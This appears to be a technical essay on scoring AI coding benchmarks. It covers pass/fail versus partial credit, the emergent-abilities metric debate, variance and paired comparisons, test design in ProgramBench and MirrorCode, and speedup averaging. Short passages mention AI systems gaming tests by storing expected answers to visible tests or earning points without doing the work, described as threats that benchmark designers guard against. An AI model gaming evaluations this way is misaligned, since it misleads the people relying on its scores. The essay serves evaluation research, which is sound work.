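A high ratio doesn't prove that a score is good. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 166, with the middle halves of the two distributions far apart. Counting steps would easily separate these two models, but within each model the number of steps had little relation to the score.

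Results from model training suggest that finer measures usually help. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaces each benchmark's usual score with a continuous one, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. With this change, the signal-to-noise ratio, defined somewhat differently from the one above, rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For 90% of the benchmarks, small models' scores became better at predicting which larger model would do best. This measure suits short answers whose correct text is known. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and for patches it has the same weakness as text similarity.

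### How an all-checks rule bends a trend

Pass/fail scoring can also misrepresent progress over time. Suppose a submission must satisfy all 50 of a task's independent checks to pass. A system that satisfies each check with probability q then passes with probability q⁵⁰.

At 90% per check, the system passes 0.5% of tasks. At 95% it passes 8%, at 98% it passes 36%, and at 99% it passes 61%. The pass rate barely changes as the system improves from 80% to 90% per check, then rises sharply over the last few points.

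Pass/fail scoring can look more sensitive than it is on the steep part of the curve. When the success rate per check rises from 98% to 99%, the pass rate rises by 24 points and the share of checks satisfied rises by only one. But the share of checks satisfied varies far less from task to task, so on 100 tasks its signal-to-noise ratio is higher, at 4.1 compared with 3.5 for the pass rate.

Real checks are not independent, since one bug can make dozens of them fail. If all 50 always passed or failed together, they would act as a single check and the curve would not bend. Most real tasks fall between full independence and this extreme.

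### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a long-running argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists tasks on which models perform near chance until they reach a certain size and then do much better. If abilities really appear like this, tests on small models give no warning of what larger ones will do, including anything dangerous.

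*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If it gets each token right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting all L tokens right is roughly p^L, which bends just like the curve for the 50 checks. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1−p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

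They tested this on models in the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scoring showed a sudden jump in performance on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

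Small test sets can also hide what weak systems are able to do. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. On a coding benchmark of 100 tasks, a system with a true pass rate of 0.5% scores zero about 61% of the time.

Wei, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, defended the original idea in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He pointed to BIG-Bench tasks where scores that give partial credit still rise sharply at the same model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues detected jumps on BIG-Bench. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their threshold, despite the leap from 20% to 90%.

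Later experiments support part of that reply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 datasets, none of them about programming. They compared each model's results with its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On four of the datasets, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then performance began to improve. The threshold remained when they tried continuous metrics on two of those four. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) covers small models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous metric.

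*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

Researchers agree more on whether smooth measures can predict sharp ones. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could, but there is now some for short programs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which continuous measures made results on HumanEval and MBPP more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the final model's computing power. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, which straightens the curve because log(q⁵⁰) is 50 log(q). This method doesn't require a graded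 score, but it does need a pass rate above zero.

A sudden rise in the pass rate of coding systems is weak evidence that their ability changed suddenly. An easy way to check is to rescore the old and new submissions with partial credit. If those scores have risen steadily, the jump in pass rate probably comes from the rule that a submission must pass every check.

### When users need the whole task done

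Pass/fail scoring can still be valid, because a nearly correct result may be useless. Wei's example is the sum 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but someone who needs the total can use neither. In software, a data migration that converts 95% of customer records correctly may be worse than no migration.

A blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both curves are accurate, but the second is the relevant one for anyone who needs the hurdle cleared. The post adds that nobody may know how to split a complex task into simpler steps until someone has solved it. Partial credit based on the wrong steps could then rise for a long time without the system getting any closer to finishing.

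Claims about what a system can be trusted to finish should therefore rest on its pass rate. But an evaluator can still use graded data to make a yes/no decision. Another commenter on Erik's post gives the example of a coach, who uses an ordinary stopwatch to decide whether to select a runner. An evaluator who records the graded result can work out the pass/fail score from it, but the graded result can't be recovered from a pass/fail score.

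If many submissions score at one end of the scale, two numbers may describe them better than one average. For outcomes such as seizure counts, where many patients have none, Erik suggests comparing the share of patients without seizures, then the number of seizures among the rest. The equivalent for code is to compare pass rates, then the average partial credit among failures. A stronger system's failures tend to be on harder tasks, so comparing partial credit is fairer on tasks that both systems failed.

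### Error from the tasks and error from the runs

A score can be off because the benchmark happened to include certain tasks, or because the system had a lucky or unlucky run. Miller separates the two. If x is a system's expected score on a task, σ² is the variance between its runs on that task, and each of n tasks gets K runs, then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

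More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. Miller gives the example of a pass/fail benchmark where the chance of passing each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each task twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Variation between runs is large enough to affect published comparisons. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by fully evaluating each of 12 setups ten times. The best and worst evaluations of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely token every time, did not remove the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason et al.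 implies that it takes about 9 runs per task to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

Graded scores vary between runs too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications over a series of requests, reports three full evaluations for several models. The standard deviation between evaluations was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The main results put Sonnet and Opus 0.001 apart, which is too small a gap to show which is better.

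With only 100 tasks, the choice of tasks usually affects scores more than run-to-run variation does. In the study by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the 95% intervals for run-to-run variation were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points, while those for the choice of tasks were between ±3.3 and ±5.5. An evaluator can use the narrower interval to support a claim that one system did better on these particular tasks, but needs the wider one to claim that it is better at this kind of work.

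The checks behind a graded score are also not independent observations, because checks on the same submission tend to pass or fail together. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with 50 checks each, and a system averages 40% with a standard deviation of 17 points between tasks. The standard error is 1.7 points, but treating all 5,000 checks as independent would give 0.7. Tasks taken from the same project can cause a milder version of this problem. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related items, and found that on one reading benchmark they were three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

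### Comparing systems on the same tasks

When both systems attempt the same tasks, the comparison should use the difference in score on each task. Some tasks are hard for everyone, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation. If r is the correlation between the two systems' task scores,

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

In the example with averages of 33 and 40, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 2.4 to 1.7 points and raises the ratio from 2.9 to 4.1. Pairing helps much less with the pass rates of 2% and 4%. Even if the better system passes both tasks that the weaker one passes, all the evidence for its lead comes from the two tasks that only it passes. If each of those two tasks were equally likely to favour either system, both would favour the same system half the time.

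Whether two error bars overlap is a poor test of whether two systems differ, as Vrdoljak and colleagues' results show. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 ± 4.3, so their intervals overlap. But the paired difference is 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5, which excludes zero. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with a paired interval from −1.4 to 9.7, so those two could be equally good.

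The same approach shows how many tasks a planned comparison needs. If d is the standard deviation of the per-task differences and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, Miller's formula for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level comes to about

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{d^2}{\delta^2}$$

With d at 17 points, 100 tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, and detecting 2 points takes nearly 570 tasks.

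A pilot can estimate d for both kinds of score. The evaluator runs two systems that should differ, such as a model and its predecessor, on a few dozen tasks and scores the same submissions both ways. For each kind of score, d is the average per-task difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The score with the larger d will need fewer tasks to separate the systems, provided it measures the right thing, although a pilot this small gives only a rough estimate.

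The scoring rule should then stay fixed for the main comparison. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* warns that choosing the cut-off that gives the most convincing result exaggerates the difference and often produces a significant finding by chance. Adjusting the weights or the pass line after seeing which system wins carries the same risk.

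## Giving credit for the share of tests passed

The simplest graded score is the share of tests passed. It adds little to pass/fail scoring when a task has one target test, but some newer benchmarks have tasks so large that hundreds of tests check different parts of the result.

### Rebuilding whole programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns 200 open-source command-line programs into tasks. The programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. An AI system receives the user documentation and the compiled program, which it can run but not read. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language and without internet access.

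A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test and the system did not cheat. Because the tasks are so hard, Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, and count a task as "almost" resolved if that share is at least 95%.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, sets the same kind of task for 25 programs. It applies the same strict rule but gives systems more help and a much larger budget.

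| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests per program | 224 to 14,645 | Hundreds to thousands |
| Tests the system can see | None | About two-thirds, which it can run at any time |
| What the tests compare | Text output, exit codes, files | Exact text output and error messages |
| Limit per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs |
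| Rule for a solved task | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Best pass rate at launch | 0% | 56% |

### Results under strict and graded scoring

In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested resolved a single ProgramBench task. The graded scores were far apart:

| Model | Resolved | At least 95% of tests | Average share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
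| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |

The 95% threshold still has a floor effect, since six of the nine models score zero on it. The two measures also rank Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 differently, but the gaps are too small to mean much. Opus 4.7 leads by six tasks to five at the 95% threshold, while Opus 4.6 leads by less than a percentage point on the average share of tests passed.

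The last column averages the share of tests passed on each of the 200 tasks, so each task counts equally. Pooling all 248,853 tests instead would give the task with the most tests 65 times the weight of the task with the fewest.

MirrorCode's strict scores separated the leading models well. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* lists pass rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. If every failed attempt had passed exactly 90%, Opus 4.7 and Gemini would have averaged about 96% and 93% of tests passed, which is close to a ceiling effect. On ProgramBench, by contrast, fewer than 5% of attempts passed more than 90% of the tests, and the median attempt passed 32%.

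Developers have since replaced all these models. Epoch AI now runs its leaderboard on only the 15 medium and large programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so its current scores are not comparable with the 56%.

### Choosing the tests

If submissions can have any internal structure, the tests have to check behaviour visible from outside. One ProgramBench test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data and confirms that the tool's integrity check accepts the file. It then changes one byte and confirms that the check rejects the file. A correct program passes this test whatever its language or design.

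Few projects have enough tests of this kind, so Yang and colleagues had an AI agent write most of them by running the original program and recording what it did. The agent wrote an average of 28 tests per task when given a single instruction to write a full set, and 52 when given six instructions, each about one kind of behaviour. In the method they adopted, the agent measures which lines of the original code its tests run and keeps writing tests for the rest. This produced a median of 750 tests, which ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests.

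A test can run a line of code without detecting an error in it. Many of the agent's early tests were weak. Some ran a program's help command and checked only that it finished without an error, so a program with a blank help page would pass.

A benchmark that gives partial credit should also count only tests that are hidden from the system. MirrorCode hides an average of 34% of its tests so that a system can't pass by storing the expected answers to the visible ones. A program made of stored answers fails under MirrorCode's strict rule, but it would score about 66% under a graded rule that counted all the tests.

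### Setting the zero point

When the task is to edit existing code, the unchanged code should score 0. For a program written from scratch, the equivalent baseline is a dummy program that does almost nothing.

Before Yang and colleagues tightened their tests, a dummy program passed 18.5% of them on average. They added an automatic check for weak tests, such as those that look only for a very short string, and had the agent rewrite any test it flagged. These changes cut the dummy's average pass rate to 3.7%. They then deleted every test that the dummy still passed.

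If deleting tests is not an option, the evaluator can rescale the scores. When the baseline passes a share b of the tests and a submission passes a share s, the rescaled score is

$$s' = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

With a baseline of 18.5%, a raw share of 60% becomes 51%. A submission that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, which the evaluator can report as 0.

Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how the tests were written. Yang and colleagues say the share of tests passed is meaningful only for comparing models and doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works.

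A dummy is also a very low baseline. A program that only prints the right help pages and rejects invalid options might pass many tests. Scoring it as a second baseline shows how much credit a system can earn for those features alone.

### Duplicate and correlated tests

An agent that writes hundreds of tests will check some behaviours many times. Exact duplicates don't change a strict score, because a program that passes one copy passes them all, but in a graded score each copy gives the behaviour more weight.

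Tests that look different can also fail for the same reason, so the number of failures can make a program seem to need much more repair than it does. BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* describes an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 to rebuild cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters. Claude's version failed 19 tests because of two bugs, one of them in how it compared upper- and lower-case letters in colour names.

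A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the information in a set of tests. If m tests have an average correlation of ρ across submissions, their average is only as precise as that of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With 770 tests and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number is about 10. Ten times as many tests would still be worth only 10, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. New tests help more if they check parts of the program that the existing ones don't reach.

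Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks modelled on ProgramBench, removes duplicate tests as part of test writing. Five leading models write tests for each program, over up to 15 separate attempts in total. Automatic checks keep only tests that run reliably, that the original program passes and that a dummy fails. Vetto then removes tests for behaviour that another test already covers, so that more attempts add coverage without giving extra credit for the same behaviour.

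Removing a test because a harder one includes it can take away partial credit. Suppose one test checks that a program reads a file, and another checks that it reads the file and sorts the contents. The second makes the first redundant for a strict score. But a program that can read the file and not sort it earns credit only from the first.

An evaluator can look for hidden duplicate tests by comparing results across many submissions. Tests that always pass or fail together may depend on the same piece of code. They may also check separate features that no system has built yet, so someone should read them before deleting any.

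### Weighting tests and groups

Even without duplicates, the number of tests for a feature is a poor measure of how important the feature is. Options and error messages are easy to test in dozens of combinations, while only a few tests may cover the program's main purpose.

Suppose a compression tool has 200 tests, of which 120 cover options and help pages, 60 cover compressing files and 20 cover restoring them. Program E can't restore any file but does everything else correctly. Program F compresses and restores files perfectly but fails 30 of the help and option tests.

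| | Options and help | Compressing | Restoring | Share of all tests | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program E | 120 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 67% |
| Program F | 90 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 85% | 92% |

Counting every test equally ranks E first, although nobody could use it to get a file back. Averaging within each group before combining the groups ranks F first. In general, if a submission passes k of the n tests in a group, and the group has weight w,

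$$s = \sum_{g} w_g \frac{k_g}{n_g}, \qquad \sum_{g} w_g = 1$$

Giving the groups equal weight is still a choice. An evaluator might instead weight them by how often people use each feature, or by how much damage a fault would do. The unweighted share is worth reporting too. If two systems swap ranks when the weights change, their order depends on the evaluator's view of what matters.

Program E still scores 67% with equal group weights, which looks too high for a compression tool that loses its users' files. Changing the weights would fix this only if restoring files made up nearly the whole score, so a feature this essential instead needs a cap on the total score when it fails.

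### How close is 95%?

A program that passes 95% of its tests may need a change to only one line, or it may lack the feature people need most, and the share alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

An example of the first kind in MirrorCode is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would take between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251. The best AI-written versions pass 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, but they score 0 under its own rule.

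A small chance of failing each test compounds even more over this many tests than in the 50-check example. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all only 46% of the time.

Requiring nearly all tests to pass, instead of all of them, is somewhat less harsh. But a fixed percentage allows more failures on tasks with more tests. At a 95% threshold, a ProgramBench submission can fail 11 tests on the task with the fewest tests, 38 on a task with the median number, and 732 on the task with the most. Those 732 could easily include every test of a major feature.

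Anyone who reports a threshold should publish the strict pass rate beside it. Yang and colleagues also plot the share of tasks that reach each score from 0 to 100%. Readers can then apply their own threshold and see whether a small change would alter the models' ranking.

Reviewers can check whether programs just below 100% are nearly finished by sorting the failed tests by cause, as in the cmatrix example, and estimating how long each fault would take to fix. This is practical because few submissions score that high.

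### What a pass rate of zero can mean

The zeros on ProgramBench led to a public argument about whether some of its tasks are possible at all.

One critic gave the example of seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data. Its tests use two commands that the documentation supplied to the AI system does not mention. To run either command, a system would have to guess its name. In the worst case, the critic argued, a program might behave normally except when someone types one secret phrase, and skill would not help a system find that phrase.

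Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a system can discover any behaviour the tests check by running the original program as the tests do. They also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no tests that use undocumented options or commands. If the critic is right about the documentation, the seqtk example contradicts that result, but it doesn't show how many other tasks have the same fault.

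The test writers recorded their expected results from the original program, so checking that this reference solution passes doesn't show whether the tests are fair. A fair test must also be one that somebody could pass without seeing the source code. Yang and colleagues ran no human trials, but estimate that an average task would take a person or team days, weeks or even months. One engineer who tried some MirrorCode tasks by hand did not recall ever reaching 100%, partly because an exact copy has to reproduce the original's bugs.

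A single impossible test is enough to make a task unsolvable under the strict rule. It takes only 0.13 points off the best possible share on a task with 770 tests, and a 95% threshold would ignore it. So the graded results help show how much of a zero pass rate bad tests could explain:

| Possible reason for a pass rate near zero | What the detailed results would show |
|---|---|
| The systems are far from finishing | Most submissions pass a low or middling share of tests |
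| The systems nearly finish | Most submissions fail a few tests, for different reasons |
| Some tests are impossible | All systems fail the same tests, even when they pass nearly everything else |
| The systems had too little time, effort or feedback | Shares rise sharply when the evaluator provides more |

ProgramBench's launch results mostly fit the first row. Even the best model passed only about half of the tests on average, and a few obscure commands can't account for that many failures.

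The fourth row probably applies too. GPT-5.4 took an average of 16 steps and spent 33 cents per task, on programs that might take a person weeks. The systems ended 98.1% of attempts themselves by submitting, so the time and step limits were not the problem. They could not see any tests, so they had no direct way to tell that their work was unfinished. MirrorCode provides that feedback, a far larger budget, and a smaller set of programs vetted for fairness. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 0% and 56%.

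The pass rate rose above zero within a week of the paper's release. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the cmatrix task at two settings that make the model reason for longer. It wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other. BestHub reports that GPT-5.5 also passed at least 95% of the tests on 26 tasks at these settings.

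Failing to solve a task doesn't show that it is impossible. The systems originally tested solved none of the 200 tasks, so by a common statistical rule, their true pass rate on similar tasks under the same conditions was probably below 3/200, or 1.5%. That bound doesn't apply to the same models given more effort or feedback.

Vetto's 50 tasks are meant to make a low score easier to interpret. Model judges check each task for poor tests and leaks of the original source code, and repair agents fix the problems the judges find. Other agents try to earn points without doing the work. If repeated repairs fail, a person examines the task and decides whether to keep it. Vetto reports the share of tasks resolved, the share almost resolved, and the mean reward, which is the average graded score. The tasks are also meant to allow partial progress without giving most of the credit for copying a program's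 surface features.

### Finding where a long task went wrong

A graded score can also help locate a failure if each part of the score corresponds to a stage of the work. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. Most candidate tasks came from university programming assignments, and others came from research and engineering work. If an assignment came with a grading program, the researchers used its output as the score. For the other tasks, they divided the requirements into smaller steps and wrote a check for each. *RealCLI* (2026) lists Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench as another benchmark that scores subtasks.

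Feng and colleagues keep the step scores for target tests and regression tests separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 98.4% on the regression steps, yet it broke something in 30% of its attempts. Averaging the two scores would have raised its overall score and hidden most of the damage. DeepSeek-V3.1 broke existing features least often, in about 12% of attempts, but it completed only 25.3% of the new work. Feng and colleagues suspect that it did less harm because it changed less.

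The distribution of step scores on the new requirements shows how far the attempts got:

| Steps completed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| 30% to under 60% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 60% to under 80% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% to under 100% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 11.7% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that most tasks stall at less than 30% completion. This was the most common range for all nine systems they tested, but only four systems had more than half of their attempts in it.

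A low score points to an early failure only if the steps depend on each other. On a task with ten steps in a strict sequence, a fault in step 3 limits the score to 20%, while an equally small fault in step 9 leaves it at 80%. On a task with ten independent steps, 20% could mean that any two work. A list of the steps passed and failed is more useful for diagnosis than the score. If the steps form a chain, an evaluator can test the later ones from a correct starting point to see whether they would have worked without the earlier fault.

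Feng and colleagues then let the systems retry with feedback from the tests. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 16.7% to 55.0%, while its average step score on the new requirements rose only from 50.7% to 63.6%. Since each passing attempt scores 100%, the attempts that still failed must have averaged about 19%. Feedback seems to have helped mainly with work that was already well advanced, and left a group of tasks on which the system made little progress.

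Step scores show where an attempt stopped, but someone has to read the record to find out why. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and found that simple coding mistakes were rarely the cause. Some systems kept rerunning the same failing command with superficial changes. Others rewrote working code when the fault was in how the computer was set up.

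## Scoring tasks that have no point of completion

The aim of some programming tasks is to make a number as low or as high as possible, such as a program's running time, its memory use, the error of a machine-learning model, or the score in an optimisation contest. Someone who cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 40 can always try for 35, so nothing marks the task as finished. The measurement is already a graded score, but an evaluator who wants a pass/fail result has to invent a pass mark.

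An evaluator can't average raw measurements directly, because seconds and megabytes have no common unit and running times on different tasks can differ a thousandfold. The evaluator first checks that the output is correct, then takes measurements under controlled conditions, converts each result to a common scale and averages over the tasks. Choices at each step can change which system ranks first.

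### Requiring correct output first

A program that does nothing is very fast, so speed should count only if the output is correct. Correctness then acts as a gate, a condition that earns no credit when met but sets the score to 0 when not met.

In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give AI systems 32 working programs, most of them scientific applications from supercomputing competitions. A system has eight hours to make each program faster by changing its algorithms, code or build settings. It can run a public test as often as it likes. A private grader then rebuilds the result and runs it, typically on four inputs, some of them larger than the public ones or newly generated. If B is the original running time, T the new one, and C is 1 for correct output and 0 otherwise, the score is

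$$r = C \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

The score is the share of running time saved. A program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that runs ten times as fast scores 0.9.

Sixteen systems each attempted 32 tasks, and 472 of the 512 attempts gave correct output. Each system was correct on at least 26 tasks, so a pass rate for correctness would barely separate them, but their average savings ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks and saved 37.9%, while Kimi K3 was correct on 28 and saved 42.5%.

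The gate needs a tolerance for small differences in output, because faster numerical code often does its arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. When Liu and colleagues graded 173 finished programs twice more, ten were judged correct once and incorrect once, so whether they got full credit or none depended on chance. Seven of the ten had numerical errors close to the tolerance, and three failed to run in one of the two gradings.

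### Measuring under controlled conditions

Running time depends on the machine and its settings as well as the code. Liu and colleagues ran one unchanged submission for GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, under four combinations of build and run settings. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the original. One build was 2.1 times as fast as the original with four threads, but slower than the original with one. A submission for another task took 11 minutes with its default thread count, on a machine with 192 processors, and 1.5 seconds with four threads.

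For the main results, the grader reserves processor cores for each program, gives it a fixed amount of memory and cuts off network access. It also alternates between timing the original and new versions, so that a slowdown on the machine affects both. Still, when Liu and colleagues graded the unmodified programs as if they were submissions, the measured speedups ranged from 0.92 to 1.02, so a single measurement of 1.02 isn't evidence of improvement. Because the score can't fall below 0, these errors don't cancel out, and the unmodified programs scored 0.4% on average.

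Differences between attempts add more noise to scores than timing does. Regrading the same programs changed a system's overall score by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation), while letting the system attempt the tasks again changed it by 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Timing one attempt repeatedly therefore does not show how good the next attempt would be.

Counting the processor instructions a program executes usually gives steadier results than timing it, but the count doesn't include time spent waiting for memory or disk. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), which compares the speed of bug fixes that already pass their tests, reports both measures.

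### Choosing the zero and the one

In the formula above, the starting program scores 0 and only a program that takes no time at all would score 1. Another approach gives 1 to a strong human result. RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, normalises scores between the starting solution and an expert's. In its simplest form, for a measurement y,

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{start}}}{y_{\text{human}} - y_{\text{start}}}$$

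A task with no point of completion can be scored by dividing the AI system's improvement over the starting value by an expert's improvement over the same value. This works whether high or low values are better. If a model's error starts at 3.5, an expert reduces it to 2.5 and the AI system reduces it to 2.75, the system scores 0.75. A system that beats the expert scores more than 1.

The result depends on how the evaluator expresses the measurement. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, an expert's version takes 20 and the AI system's takes 10:

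| Quantity in the formula | Start | Human | AI system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time in seconds | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1.13 |
| Speedup | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Logarithm of speedup | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.43 |

All three versions put the AI system ahead of the expert, but they give very different impressions of the lead.

Tasks with little room for improvement mostly add noise. If the expert had only cut the time from 100 seconds to 95, a timing error of 3 seconds would move the score by 0.6. A badly configured starting program also lets submissions earn credit just for changing settings. To measure this, Liu and colleagues applied standard compiler and thread settings without changing the source code. These settings earned an average of 3.85%, and nearly half of that came from GROMACS, which ran 2.23 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at GROMACS reached 2.18 to 2.21 times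 the original speed, no better than the standard settings.

Several benchmarks take tasks from real projects in which a developer has already made the code faster, and compare the AI system's speedup with the developer's. *PerfAgent* (2026) gives the usual ratio, the AI system's speedup divided by the human's. *GSO* (2025) notes that a human target makes results less dependent on the machine. Some dependence remains. Liu and colleagues cite a later study that reran the human patches from three such benchmarks on different machines and found that many tasks did not consistently meet the benchmarks' own validity rules. The score also depends on how hard the developer tried, since a quick improvement is easier to match than the result of a month of tuning.

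### Averaging speedups

For n speedups, the three common averages are

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{1}{n}\sum s_i, \qquad \text{geometric} = \Big(\prod s_i\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{n}{\sum 1/s_i}$$

Suppose system P speeds up three programs by factors of 1, 2 and 16, and system Q makes each of them three times as fast:

| | Speedups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
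|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 1, 2, 16 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| System Q | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

P is far ahead on the arithmetic mean, slightly ahead on the geometric mean and well behind on the harmonic mean.

The right mean depends on what the user wants from the faster programs. If the user runs each of the three programs once, and each originally took 16 minutes, the original total is 48 minutes. P's versions take 16, 8 and 1 minutes, or 25 in total, and Q's take 16 in total. Dividing 48 by these totals gives 1.9 and 3.0, the harmonic means. If each program instead runs for a fixed hour and the user wants as much output as possible, the arithmetic mean is the right one. The geometric mean treats every doubling as equally valuable, whichever program it happens in. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) recommends it for benchmark suites, where no program's running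 time makes it more important than the others.

The geometric mean also gives the same ranking whatever baseline the evaluator chooses, unlike the arithmetic mean. Suppose version A of a program takes 1 second on the first input and 2 seconds on the second, while version B takes 2 seconds and 1 second. B's speedups over A are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. A's speedups over B also average 1.25, so each version appears to be 25% faster than the other.

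No unweighted mean of speedups reflects the total time saved when the original running times differ widely. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) gives the example of a three-day program that becomes 1.05 times as fast and a three-second program that becomes 3 times as fast. The arithmetic mean of the two speedups is about 2, but the first change saves more than three hours and the second saves two seconds.

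The share of running time saved is closely related to the harmonic mean. If a program that fails or gets no faster counts as a speedup of 1, the average saving is exactly

$$\bar{r} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{harmonic mean}}$$

Liu and colleagues also report the geometric mean, and the two measures rank some systems differently. GPT-6.1 Sol saved 49.2% of running time and Kimi K3 saved 42.5%, but Kimi K3 had a geometric mean of 2.47, compared with 2.42 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi K3 made 7 programs at least five times as fast, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 5. GPT-6.1 Sol at least doubled the speed on 16 tasks, compared with 13 for Kimi K3. Neither lead is certain, because each system had only one attempt per task.

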